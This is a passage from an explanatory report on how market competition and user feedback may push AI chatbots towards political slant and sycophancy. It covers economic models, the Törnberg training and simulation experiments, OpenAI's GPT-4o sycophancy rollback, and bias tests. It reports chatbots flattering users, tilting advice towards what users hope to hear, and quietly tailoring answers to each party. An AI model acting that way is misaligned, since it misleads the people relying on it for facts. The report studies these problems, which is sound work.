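n = (c·d + k·b) / (c + k),

an average of the data and her belief. Suppose a study finds that rent control reduced the number of rental homes by 6%, while the tenant expected no change. If *c* and *k* are equal, a paper written for her will leave the impression of a 3% reduction.

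| Readers | One paper | Two competing papers |
|---|---|---|
| Want only accuracy | No slant | No slant, at a lower price |
| Dislike contradiction and share a belief | Slants towards that belief | Both slant towards it just as much, at a lower price |
| Dislike contradiction and hold different beliefs | Slants towards the middle, if beliefs aren't too far apart | Slant towards opposite points, beyond the most extreme readers |

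When readers share a belief, a newspaper that reported with less slant would lose them to its rival, so competition lowers the price but does not change the slant. Similarly, every chatbot provider might give the same slant to Americans who ask about a foreign country that most Americans distrust.

When readers' beliefs differ, two papers move apart to avoid a price war. If they printed similar news, each could take the other's readers by charging slightly less, until neither made a profit. Suppose readers' beliefs run evenly from −1 on the left to +1 on the right, and *c* and *k* both equal 1. Papers that slant towards −0.5 and +0.5 can each charge 1 unit. They can charge 2 at −1 and +1, and 3 at −1.5 and +1.5. They stop there because a paper that went further would lose too many readers. If the left-wing paper alone moved to −2, it could charge 7% more but would lose 8% of its readers.

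Chatbot providers have less reason to move apart, because the main versions of their chatbots are free. When prices are fixed, a provider gains users by moving towards the middle, so two free products in this model would tend to meet there. Subscriptions and limits on free use work somewhat like prices, so providers still have some motive to differ. But Burn-Murdoch found that all the leading chatbots drew simulated users away from extreme positions, the opposite of what the two papers in the model do.

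A reader who buys both the left-wing and the right-wing paper can still recover the facts, because each prints the facts that the other leaves out. Mullainathan and Shleifer conclude that variety among readers does more for accuracy than competition does. If both papers slant the same way, the second helps much less, because the reader learns only what the less slanted paper prints. The tenant will often be in this position. When chatbots differed in the Washington Post's test, usually one was one-sided and the other balanced, so the balanced answer alone would give her most of what she could learn from both.

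Personalisation makes comparing chatbots even less useful. Unlike a newspaper, which prints the same edition for everyone, a chatbot can tailor its answers to each user. Each provider then faces one reader with one belief, and the model predicts that they will all slant their answers towards that belief unless she keeps it to herself.

### Agreement as a sign of quality

Newspapers can slant their reports even when readers want only the truth, as *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) showed. Readers can't directly see how good a source is, so they judge it partly by whether its reports fit what they already believe. A newspaper that wants a reputation for quality then has a reason to slant its reports towards those beliefs, even though this can leave everyone in the market worse off, including the newspapers.

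Suppose a tenant is 80% sure that rent control wouldn't reduce the number of rental homes. She thinks a new chatbot is equally likely to be reliable, meaning always right, or to be guessing at random. If it agrees with her, the probability that it is reliable rises from 50% to 62%, since 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5) = 0.62. If it disagrees, the probability falls to 29%. She is reasoning correctly in both cases, but a provider that knows she is wrong will lose some of her trust if its chatbot tells her so.

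The incentive changes if she later finds out the truth. A chatbot that correctly disagreed with her would then have a 67% chance of being reliable, while one that wrongly agreed would have no chance. So Gentzkow and Shapiro's model predicts less bias when people receive independent evidence about what happened. It also predicts that competition between independently owned outlets can reduce bias, for example because a rival's accurate report makes a false one easier to expose.

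This restraint should work best when users soon find out whether an answer was right. A voter who gets the wrong polling place from a chatbot will probably find out. The effect of rent control on housing may take years to measure, and people will still argue about the cause. Nothing that happens later will show whether abortion is wrong. Providers should therefore have the strongest reason to accommodate users on moral questions. Timoneda's results on climate change and abortion fit this prediction, though developers may simply have trained their models to be firm where experts agree.

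Which of the two models describes their users matters to providers. People who use agreement as a clue to quality might switch chatbots if they saw good evidence about each one's accuracy, while people who enjoy agreement for its own sake might not. In Heseltine and colleagues' experiment, the partisan gap remained despite a reward for accuracy, which is easier to explain if many users treat agreement as a clue to quality.

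### Advice tilted towards what the user hopes

Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, modelled an AI adviser that knows more than the user and aims both to be accurate and to make her feel well off. It therefore slants its advice towards what she would like to believe. They study one adviser rather than a market, but competition could easily give a provider the same aims, because users who feel good about an answer may be more likely to come back.

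The tilt makes advice more pleasing on average and less dependent on the facts. A user who understands the adviser's motive can correct for the first effect, as she could correct a thermometer that always reads three degrees too high. But she can't learn much from answers that barely change with the facts.

Suppose the tenant scores how favourable a chatbot's answer is to rent control. Scores vary by chance from one answer to the next, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and rent control is equally likely to be harmless or harmful. The table, again with invented numbers, shows her chance of correctly guessing whether rent control is harmful.

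| Chatbot | Average score if rent control is harmless | Average score if it is harmful | Correct guesses by a user who knows the averages | Correct guesses by a user who assumes the chatbot is frank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 8 | 2 | 93% | 93% |
| Always 2 points too favourable | 10 | 4 | 93% | 84% |
| Favourable whatever the facts | 9 | 7 | 69% | 57% |

A user who knows that a chatbot's answers are tilted by a constant amount can correct for the tilt completely. When the answers hardly depend on the facts, knowing this helps only a little, because ordinary variation in wording hides the small effect the facts still have. A naive user does worse, since she takes a score of 7 as good news when it is a warning. In Egorov and Sonin's model, naive users let their political preferences distort their beliefs about facts, and people with different preferences polarise.

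Egorov and Sonin find another reason that being alert to the problem isn't a complete solution. Greater sophistication can help users interpret advice but make the advice itself worse. Being well informed helps more reliably, because the adviser gives better-informed users more informative and less slanted answers. In a simulation by Chandra and colleagues, users who suspected sycophancy quickly recognised a very sycophantic chatbot and grew sceptical of it. A provider with alert users therefore has a reason to keep its flattery moderate.

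The distortion matters most when users' hopes differ from their beliefs, as they would if the tenant wanted rent control to work but suspected that it didn't. The people most at risk may therefore be doubters looking for reassurance rather than committed supporters, who already believe what they would like to be true.

Egorov and Sonin also propose a way to test advisers when nobody knows the right answer: vary users' stated preferences and prior beliefs separately. One user might hope that rent control works and expect it to, while another hopes it works but expects it to fail. The pattern of answers can show how strongly the advice depends on the facts. Most existing audits change only the user's politics or opinion, so they can detect accommodation but can't measure how much information users lose as a result.

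### Rival providers with different aims

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, competition can serve a user well even if no provider shares her aims. In one example, a doctor consults chatbots sponsored by drug companies. Every company wants patients to recover, but each also wants the doctor to prescribe its own drug. One company's extra prescription is another's loss, so averaging the companies' interests cancels out their preferences for particular drugs and leaves only the interest in recovery.

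The general condition is that some weighted average of the providers' interests comes close to the user's. If *U*₁ to *U*ₘ are the benefits that *m* providers get when the user takes action *a* and the true state of the world is *y*, and *u* is her own benefit, there must be weights *w* that are zero or more and add up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₘUₘ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

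for every action and state. The user's interests then lie within, or very near, the range that the providers' interests span.

In one version of the model, each provider first fixes how its chatbot will behave. The user evaluates all the chatbots and picks the one that will help her most. Once no provider can gain by changing its chatbot alone, her expected benefit is at least

V − 2ε,

where *V* is what she would get from a provider that shared her aims exactly.

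Suppose the doctor is getting less than this. Any company could win her by switching to the behaviour that is best for her, and her benefit would then rise by more than 2ε. Because her benefit is nearly an average of the companies' benefits, at least one company would gain too. That company would switch, so the market can't have settled yet.

Consulting several advisers isn't enough if they ignore one another. Collina and colleagues illustrate this with a judge, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The suspect has a two-thirds chance of being guilty. The prosecutor gains only from convictions and the defence lawyer only from acquittals, but both gain more when the verdict is right. Together, their interests add up to the judge's. If each lawyer assumes the judge hears nobody else, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer says "innocent" whenever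 the suspect is innocent and half the time when the suspect is guilty, which makes the claim just credible enough to win an acquittal. The judge is then right two-thirds of the time, the same as if she convicted everyone.

Once the prosecutor takes the defence lawyer into account, revealing the truth doubles the prosecutor's expected gain, and the judge always reaches the right verdict. The tenant's three chatbots are more like the lawyers who ignore each other, unless their makers design them for users who compare answers.

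The theorem also requires providers to have a stake in what the user decides. A drug company cares what the doctor prescribes even if she uses a rival's chatbot. But a company that earns the same however the tenant votes has no interest in her vote, so there is nothing to combine with other companies' interests to match hers. It competes for her business, so it has the same incentive as the newspapers to offer whatever she likes.

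The benefit the result guarantees therefore depends on what the user wants. In the theorem, her benefit comes only from her action and the true state of the world, as when a doctor prescribes the right drug for an illness, and not from the pleasure of hearing that she is right. If the tenant cares only about voting for rent control, whatever its effects, a provider that shared her aims exactly would have no reason to tell her about those effects, and neither would one that competition had made equally good for her. If she does care about the effects but chooses the chatbot whose answers feel best, the guarantee fails, because it relies on her choosing the chatbot that leads to the best decisions.

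It is also hard to tell whether real providers meet the condition. Collina and colleagues used Pew survey questions to compare individual Americans' answers with those of nine language models. The best weighted combination of models usually matched a person better than any single model did. This is encouraging, but it concerns the models' answers, not their makers' interests. *POW* (2025), a study of the political views that models will express, found that most seemed unable to argue for the authoritarian left or the liberal right, so users with those views may fall outside the range that the models cover.

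Competition also doesn't cancel out interests that all providers share. If the tenant's city voted on a data centre tax, every provider might prefer the same result, and adding more providers with the same interest wouldn't help her.

In Collina and colleagues' simulated markets, users usually gained significantly when a second provider joined the first. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) studies a single misaligned adviser with no rival. Even someone who uses whatever chatbot came with her phone can benefit from competition if the chatbot behaves the same way with everybody, because she gets any improvements its maker makes to attract users who do compare.

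### What else providers are selling

The newspapers in the economists' model sell only news, but people also use chatbots to write code, draft letters and get help with homework. Political questions are a small part of that use, so a user would have to care a lot about agreement to choose a worse product for it. Measured demand for extra sycophancy is also weak outside personal matters. A provider will usually gain more users by improving its model's general ability than by changing its answers on political questions such as rent control.

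Business customers give providers another reason to avoid partisan answers. *The Politics of AI* found that large numbers of both Democrats and Republicans use AI at work, so an employer who buys a chatbot for the whole staff is likely to be buying it for both. A partisan answer could annoy some employees without making anyone more productive.

Governments are also customers and can set terms for providers. *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* describes guidance that encourages companies to make models "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral" by default, with an exception for partisan judgements that a user has prompted or can readily see. A provider can therefore give conservative users conservative answers when they ask for them, without building a conservative product. The essay argues that companies should let users make this choice openly instead of quietly personalising political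 advice.

Bad publicity also gives providers a reason to be cautious. A screenshot of one partisan answer can spread widely, while balanced answers rarely make news. That publicity could hurt a company with hundreds of millions of users far more than a reputation for political advice would help it.

But caution doesn't guarantee accuracy. In the week before Japan's general election in February 2026, researchers asked five models from three companies which party various fictional voters should support. According to Stanford's Asia-Pacific research centre, APARC, the models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party to voters with left-leaning views. The researchers attribute this to the information the models could reach. *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, an essay by one of them, explains that news organisations increasingly block the programs that collect web pages for AI companies,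 while some campaign sites stay open. It adds that models built to avoid accusations of bias often repeat political claims instead of evaluating them.

The three companies in Japan didn't need to compete for left-wing voters, or agree on anything, to end up giving the same advice.

### When providers would specialise

Large general providers should all come to give cautious answers to political and moral questions, as long as they sell one product to people of all parties and those people care more about its other uses. The evidence on news audiences supports this prediction by suggesting that balanced answers can satisfy customers from both parties.

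The available models also look fairly similar in their sycophancy. All 54 that Conlon and Schwardmann tested favoured the user's leaning. The test may understate the differences between models, because in about a quarter of cases the researchers found no arguments for or against the user's leaning and counted these as evenly balanced.

Providers that converge on a cautious default can still personalise their answers. A company's chatbot can decline to endorse a candidate, present both sides to a user it knows nothing about, and shift towards the views of a user who states her politics. This lets the company keep customers from both parties. Mullainathan and Shleifer note that one owner of two newspapers would slant them to suit readers' tastes but, with no rival to differentiate from, wouldn't slant them beyond the views of the most extreme readers. A chatbot that adapts to each user in effect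 offers every reader a separate edition, which leaves less of a market for openly partisan rivals.

Specialising makes more sense for a small company with few customers to offend. Gab can gain from a conservative chatbot even if most of the public would never use it. An owner may also accept losing some customers to advance political aims, a motive that Mullainathan and Shleifer deliberately leave out of their model. Companies would have more reason to specialise if the leading chatbots became so similar in quality and price that politics was one of the few differences left, or if disputes gave companies lasting partisan reputations.

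Specialised products are most likely to be ones used mainly for politics, such as voter guides and apps for supporters of one party. Their makers can rent a model from a general provider and add their own instructions and sources, rather than train one. Truth Search suggests that making a rented model reliably partisan takes more than giving it a list of conservative outlets.

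## How user feedback can drive models apart

In the economists' models, a provider chooses its slant to suit its customers. Chatbots could also diverge without anyone choosing it. If Republicans and Democrats use different chatbots, and each provider trains its model on its own users' ratings, the models may move in different political directions. Users might then notice a larger difference between the chatbots and sort themselves more sharply by party, which would make the next round of ratings differ even more. Törnberg and colleagues call this loop the centrifugal alignment spiral.

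The spiral requires that people with different politics choose different models, that their feedback changes the models' answers, and that these changes affect which models people choose next. In an experiment by Heseltine and colleagues, Republicans favoured Grok and Democrats favoured Claude, which is evidence that politics affects choice. Törnberg and colleagues tested the effect of feedback by training their own models, then simulated a market in which choice and feedback influence each other. Nobody has yet tested whether people would choose between models because of differences that feedback had created.

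### Training two copies of one model

The training experiment used OpinionQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys that includes Democrats' and Republicans' answers. Törnberg and colleagues took 500 questions on which the parties differed most and had an open model write eight answers to each question, each choosing one survey option. Simulated Democrats then preferred answers that chose the option most popular among real Democrats and rejected answers that chose the least popular one. Simulated Republicans did the same with real Republicans' survey answers.

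The researchers made two copies of the model and gave each copy 50 simulated users per question. One copy's users were 90% Democrats, and the other's were 90% Republicans. Suppose a question asks whether the government should limit rents, and most Democrats say yes while most Republicans say no. About 45 of the first copy's users would prefer "yes" and about five would prefer "no", and the second copy would get the reverse.

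These judgements were the training data for direct preference optimisation, a training method that needs no separate reward model. It makes the model more likely to give the preferred answer, and less likely to give the rejected one, than the starting model was.

The researchers then asked both copies 160 new questions that also divided the parties, without mentioning the user's politics. They counted how often the copies chose different options, and checked whether the differences had a political direction. For the direction, they gave each option a margin,

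m = (share of Democrats who chose it) − (share of Republicans who chose it).

If 60% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans chose "yes", while 30% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans chose "no", the margin (the Democratic share minus the Republican share) is 0.35 for "yes" and −0.35 for "no". A Democratic-trained copy that answers "yes" and a Republican-trained copy that answers "no" are then 0.70 apart in the expected direction.

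| Model | Parameters (adjustable numbers) | Unseen questions on which the copies chose different options |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 40.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 7 billion | 12.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 billion | 20.6% |

These are averages over five complete runs per model. In every run, the copy with mostly Democratic users gave answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats than the other copy's answers. If the direction had been random, there would have been a 1 in 32 chance of all five runs of a given model going that way.

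The consistent direction is better evidence than the percentages. Training involves some randomness, so two copies can end up answering differently even if their users have the same politics. The researchers didn't train such a pair for comparison, so randomness may account for some of the 40.9%.

The strength of the training also had a large effect. When the researchers went through the data once instead of twice and made smaller adjustments at each step, the Qwen copies differed on only 3.1% of questions and the Mistral copies on 3.8%.

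### Excluded topics and pooled feedback

Feedback on some political subjects can change a model's answers on others. To test this, Törnberg and colleagues removed one of four subject areas from the training questions, trained new pairs of copies on the rest, and tested them only on the omitted area. The areas were foreign policy, economic policy and welfare, government and media, and culture and immigration.

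Qwen's copies still chose different options on 39.8% of questions, or 33.7% with a different prompt format. The political gap between them was two-thirds to a little over four-fifths as large as it was with all four areas included. Mistral's copies showed a stable political gap mainly on economic policy and welfare. GPT-OSS's copies often differed, but the direction of the difference varied with the subject and the prompt. The foreign policy test had only eight questions, so its results are weak evidence for any model.

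On this evidence, users who rated only answers about immigration might shift some models' answers on rent control, but it would be hard to predict which models.

The researchers used a smaller version of Qwen, with half a billion parameters, to test the effects of adding feedback and mixing audiences. With 10, 20 and 50 simulated users per question, the copies differed on 20.6%, 26.9% and 32.9% of questions, respectively. In a separate experiment with 20 users per question, the researchers replaced some of each copy's partisan users with users who reflected the whole survey population.

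| Share of users drawn from the whole population | Questions on which the copies chose different options |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

The researchers ran each condition only once, except that both experiments included a pair of copies with 20 users per question and no pooling. The result was 26.9% in one experiment and 31.9% in the other, which gives an idea of how much chance matters. That five-point difference is almost as large as each step in the experiment on the amount of feedback, so the rise there is uncertain. The fall from 31.9% to 3.8% is far too large for chance to explain. The remaining 3.8% is probably close to what chance alone produces in this model, since both copies then had the same kind of users.

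The 75% pooling row is also the closest to the sorting that researchers have measured. If the parties are the same size, mixing one part of a 90/10 audience with three parts of an evenly split one gives a 60/40 audience, which is about what the 19.9-point gap in Heseltine and colleagues' paid task implies for two models. The copies in that row still differed on 10% of questions, so milder sorting might have some effect too. The comparison is rough because the pooled users all had the same preferences instead of dividing by party.

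### A simulated market

For the simulation, Törnberg and colleagues placed 5,000 users and four models on a line from −1 (left) to +1 (right). The users clustered around −0.4 and +0.4, while the models started close to 0, with small random differences. In each of 100 rounds, every user gave every model a score,

U = −α|x − z| + ρs,

and chose model *m* with probability

P(m) = e^(U_m) / (e^(U_1) + e^(U_2) + e^(U_3) + e^(U_4)).

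Here *x* is the user's position and *z* is the model's. The sensitivity *α* is how much political distance matters to the user, and *s* is 1 if the user chose the same model in the previous round and 0 otherwise. The weight *ρ* is how strongly that earlier choice inclines the user to choose the model again.

Each user then gave the chosen model feedback equal to his or her own position plus some random noise. Every model moved according to

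new z = z + η(f − z) − λz,

where *f* is the average feedback from the model's own users, *η* is how strongly the model responds to it, and *λ* is how strongly the provider pulls the model back towards a neutral baseline at 0. Engineers call this kind of pull regularisation. The main simulation used *α* = 4, *η* = 0.05, *λ* = 0.01 and *ρ* = 0.

Suppose 90% of a model's users are at +0.4 and 10% are at −0.4. Their average is 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.32. The model stops moving when the pull of its users equals the pull towards neutral, so that η(0.32 − z) = λz, or

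z = 0.32 × η / (η + λ).

With the values above, the model settles at 0.27. If the provider raises *λ* to 0.05, it settles at 0.16.

But the audience can change as the models move. Suppose there are only two models, at −0.27 and +0.27. A user at +0.4 is 0.54 closer to the right-hand model and, with *α* = 4, chooses it 90% of the time. Each model therefore attracts roughly the 90/10 audience that keeps it where it is. If the models are instead at −0.16 and +0.16, the same user chooses the right-hand model only 78% of the time. Its audience then averages about 0.23 instead of 0.32, and both models drift back towards the centre.

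In the main simulation, small initial differences between the models grew, and so did the political differences between their audiences. Models nearly always kept their original left-to-right order. A model could therefore end up with a clear political position because it happened to start slightly to one side, even if its provider never chose a position.

The researchers also let users choose among the models as before but shuffled their feedback among the models. The differences between models largely disappeared, so the spiral depends on each model learning from its own users. Giving all the models the same pooled feedback had a similar effect.

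### How much politics has to matter

The simulation's equations also give a rough idea of when small differences grow. The average user is about 0.41 from the centre. While all the models are still close to the centre, one that is a small distance *z* to the right attracts users whose average position is about 0.41αz. It keeps moving right only if η(0.41αz − z) is greater than λz, which means

α > (1 + λ/η) / 0.41.

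With *η* = 0.05, the spiral happens only if *α* is above about 2.9 when *λ* = 0.01, or above about 4.9 when *λ* = 0.05. The stronger pull towards neutral would therefore stop the spiral even at the main simulation's *α* of 4.

Heseltine and colleagues' experiment doesn't measure *α* directly, because the gap between the parties also depends on how different the models seemed to users. Törnberg and colleagues therefore assumed a distance. If one of two models is 2*d* closer to a user than the other, the choice rule and the gap *g* between the parties give

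α = ln[(1 + g) / (1 − g)] / (2d).

For the 19.9-point gap, *g* is 0.199 and the logarithm is 0.403. If *d* is 0.10, dividing the logarithm by 0.2 gives a sensitivity of about 2; if *d* is 0.05, dividing it by 0.1 gives about 4. The remaining values in the table come from the same calculation for the smaller gap in the experiment's first task.

| Gap between the parties | α if *d* = 0.05 | α if *d* = 0.10 |
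|---|---|---|
| 10.3 points, first task | 2.07 | 1.03 |
| 19.9 points, paid task | 4.03 | 2.02 |

The main simulation used the only one of the four values above 2.9, which combines the larger gap with the smaller assumed distance. With any of the other three, small differences between the models would fade unless something else kept them apart.

Loyalty could lower the threshold enough for the two values near 2 to just exceed it. The experiment's repeat rate of 71% corresponds to *ρ* = 1.99, and adding this to the approximation lowers the threshold from 2.9 to about 1.8. But some of this loyalty may reflect the models' politics, which *α* already covers, so adding the full 1.99 probably counts part of it twice.

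The experiment is therefore compatible with either a spiral or no spiral. Törnberg and colleagues reach the same conclusion after running the simulation over a wide range of values. Measuring how far apart users think the models are would narrow that range considerably.

### From the experiment to real chatbots

Törnberg and colleagues used the 90/10 audiences as a stress test, not as an estimate of how politically sorted users are now. At least three-quarters of chatbot users in each party have used ChatGPT, so its feedback probably comes from a politically mixed group. Grok and Claude have far fewer users, and their audiences could be more one-sided.

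The synthetic feedback also had a stronger political signal than real ratings would. Simulated Republicans always preferred the available option that was most popular among Republicans, so even a narrow lead became a unanimous preference. Real Republicans disagree with one another, and they may give a thumbs-up because an answer is clear or a thumbs-down because it is slow. The experiment also used the same survey data to generate the feedback and to measure political direction. Finally, choosing an option from a list is only one way a model can show a slant.

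It is hard to know how the results would apply to the much larger models behind the leading chatbots. The smallest of the three main models changed most, but the largest changed more than the middle one, so size alone doesn't explain the pattern. The researchers also adjusted only a small set of added parameters, which differs from how companies train commercial models.

The most important missing evidence is about users. Törnberg and colleagues suggest a blinded experiment in which people choose between the Democratic-trained and Republican-trained copies. Törnberg and colleagues also found that most people could tell which side each of two fact-checking bots was on, but the researchers had built those bots to take sides. Most users might not notice a difference between two models that answer one question in ten differently.

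The simulation also leaves out price, speed and ability. A conservative who chooses a chatbot because it writes better code sends feedback to its provider regardless of the chatbot's politics, which makes the providers' audiences more alike.

Other theoretical work suggests that services can specialise even when politics plays no part. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (2022) studied users who move towards services that make fewer errors for them, while each service retrains on its current users. In every stable outcome, each group of users ended up with a single service. Users can benefit from this, because several specialised services can make fewer errors than one service for everybody.

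This divergence can harm people outside a service's usual audience. In *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice*, Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026) assumed that users go to a favourite platform out of habit with probability *τ*, and otherwise go to whichever platform predicts best for them. They proved that if *τ* is at least one half, a provider can end up serving its own users perfectly and everyone else arbitrarily badly, even though a single model could serve them all well. This happens because the provider gets no data from people who don't use it, and its poor predictions for them give them no reason to start.

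Narang and colleagues also found that a provider can counter this by putting questions to rival models and training partly on their answers. This works if the provider learns from a good market leader or if most of its rivals are good. Companies already do something like this. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists third-party models among the sources of its synthetic training data. If providers also learn from one another's answers on political questions, this could partly offset the tendency of separate audiences to drive their models apart.

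### One model that answers each party differently

A model could also learn to give each party's users the answers they like, without moving left or right overall. Törnberg and colleagues tested this by training each model on an even mixture of Democratic and Republican preferences. Each training example stated the user's party, so the model could learn which answers each party preferred. The researchers then asked the same 160 unseen questions with the user identified as a Democrat, as a Republican or not at all.

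Mistral gave Democrats and Republicans different answers on about 19% to 24% of the questions, depending on the prompt format. Qwen did so on only 3% to 4%, and GPT-OSS's results varied with the format. Mistral had changed least in the main experiment and Qwen most, so the two may have learned from partisan feedback in different ways. With only one run per model, the pattern could also be a coincidence.

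If commercial models behave like Mistral, personalisation could weaken the spiral, because a provider that keeps users from both parties still gets feedback from both. But the two sides could still get different answers without knowing it.

Real feedback may encourage models to tailor answers to each user's politics more often than it shifts a model toward one side for everyone. Users rarely state their party, but a model can learn in training to connect clues in their messages with the answers that people like them rate highly. The experiment made this connection much easier to learn by stating the user's party every time.

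### What providers do with their users' feedback

Companies train models on feedback from their own users but publish little about how. The most detailed account is Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used the heart emoji, or "Love" reaction, that people can add to an answer from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about 0.1% of answers received one. They trained a reward model to predict which answers would, then used it alongside separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. They chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using Meta AI a week or two later.

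In tests of the resulting models on live users, Love reactions rose by 9.7% when the heart score had a weight of 0.1, against 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. With a weight of 0.3 they rose by 28%, but the helpfulness score fell further. The models became more cheerful, and heavy training on hearts could lead them to end conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

This shows that feedback from a tiny share of users can noticeably change a model's manner, but it is weaker evidence for a political spiral. The hearts were concentrated in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, so they carry little information about users' political views. Han and colleagues also don't report whether the model's political answers changed.

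User feedback probably made one OpenAI model more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI later concluded that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The small group of users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it. OpenAI launched it even though some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, then withdrew it within days. A model that flatters everyone gives each side more of what it wants, so this episode looks more like the party-cue experiment than like two models moving apart.

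European rules now require some disclosure. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that providers must say whether they trained a model on data from users' interactions with their products. The answers from the main companies suggest that the practice is common:

- OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on interactions with products such as ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, subject to users' settings and opt-outs. It answered "no" for interactions with GPT-6 Astra itself.
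- SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) lists conversations with Grok as well as posts from X.
- Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, says the company may use chats that people submit through the thumbs and feedback buttons, or otherwise allow it to use.
- Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists users' interactions with the model, subject to their controls. Google also names chats with its Gemini apps as a source for Gemma 4, a separate open model.

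Keeping chats out of training data often takes some effort. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) found that all the developers it studied used people's chats for training by default, and that some offered no way to opt out.

A company that uses chats for training might reward answers that users liked, or it might only use the chats to find common mistakes or as examples for experts to correct. The four companies don't disclose how many ratings go into training, how much weight they carry, or whether political answers get special treatment. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of an index of AI developers' openness, gave Google a score of zero for disclosing its main sources of usage data. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* found the European summaries vague and incomplete, and could find none for 46 models.

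Without those details, outsiders would have trouble recognising a spiral. Grok is the most obvious candidate, since Republicans favour it on X and its maker trains on conversations with it. Its answers on economic policy also moved to the right in 2025, but Musk had publicly promised to change answers he disliked, which is a simpler explanation. Researchers would need to know what Grok's users rated highly before each update, and how much those ratings counted, to distinguish the two explanations.

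## Fixing one model when users can choose another

A provider can make its model less sycophantic or less slanted by changing the model's training and instructions, and by testing it before release. But these changes reach only the people who use that model, and some of them may take their questions to another chatbot.

### What a provider can change

A provider can start with the feedback that goes into training. As OpenAI explains, it trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The weight of each signal shapes how the model behaves. Suppose a flattering but mistaken answer scores 0.2 for accuracy and 0.9 for popularity, while a frank and correct answer scores 0.8 and 0.4. If popularity has a weight of *w* and accuracy has the rest, the totals are

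flattering = 0.2(1 − w) + 0.9w

frank = 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w.

Training favours the frank answer until *w* reaches about 0.55, and the flattering one after that. A provider can therefore keep using popularity as a signal if it keeps the weight low enough.

Because the result flips at a threshold, several changes that each look harmless can together cause a sudden shift. OpenAI thinks something like this happened with the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Changes involving feedback, memory and fresher data had each looked beneficial alone, but together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to change how it collects feedback and to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help when users tire of flattery or an answer turns out to be wrong. It would help less when a user asks about a quarrel, because she may stay satisfied for years with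 a chatbot that took her side.

The choice of raters also matters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 mentions crowd workers who help improve the company's models by choosing between answers. A worker judging an answer about a stranger's quarrel probably has less reason to reward agreement than the person who had the quarrel.

Written instructions work faster than retraining. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt late on the Sunday after the update's release, which reduced the problem while engineers prepared to restore the earlier version. Anthropic also uses the system prompt to promote political balance. According to Fortune (2025), it instructs Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions and persuasive rhetoric, to use neutral terms, and to be able to pass the "Ideological Turing Test", which means describing a view so well that its supporters would accept the description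 as their own.

Anthropic also trains Claude to have these traits, then adds the instructions to every conversation on Claude.ai. An app another company builds on the same model can have a different system prompt, so only the trained part of the fix is sure to reach its users.

### Testing for slant and sycophancy

A provider needs a way to tell whether a fix worked. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. One of the five is neutral, two lean mildly left or right, and two are emotionally charged. In a charged conservative question about the border, for example, the user says that the country is being invaded and asks why the military isn't involved.

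Another AI model, GPT-5 thinking, grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It checks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the answering model's own, covering one side more fully without being asked to, and refusing to answer without good reason. Amplifying the user's view is a form of sycophancy, while presenting opinions as its own and covering one side more fully are closer to slant.

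GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models. Among those earlier models, o3 had a worst-case score of 0.138 and GPT-4o had one of 0.107. Answers to neutral and mildly slanted questions showed little bias. Answers to charged questions showed moderate bias, and charged liberal questions had the largest effect.

OpenAI also applied the test to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all answers showed signs of political bias. Most of the sampled answers had nothing to do with politics, but even if only one in twenty was political, fewer than 0.2% of the political answers would be biased by this measure. The Washington Post, by contrast, found that 80% of GPT-5.5's short answers contained only left-leaning arguments. Ordinary users ask more factual questions and get longer replies, which could explain part of the gap. The rest may come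 from differences in the model version or in what each test counts as bias.

Anthropic's test compares a model's answers to opposite requests. eWeek's *Anthropic* describes 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 political topics. AI graders score the answers for even-handedness, acknowledgement of opposing views, and refusals. A model loses marks for even-handedness if it writes a long defence of one side and a single sentence for the other. The table adds newer scores from Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026).

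| Model | Even-handedness | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | November 2025 |
| Grok 4 | 96% | November 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | November 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | November 2025 |
| GPT-5 | 89% | November 2025 |
| Llama 4 | 66% | November 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | April 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95% | April 2026 |

Later Claude models have improved on some of these measures. Anthropic found Opus 4.8 substantially more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing views. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 described the model as slightly more even-handed on political prompts than Opus 5.

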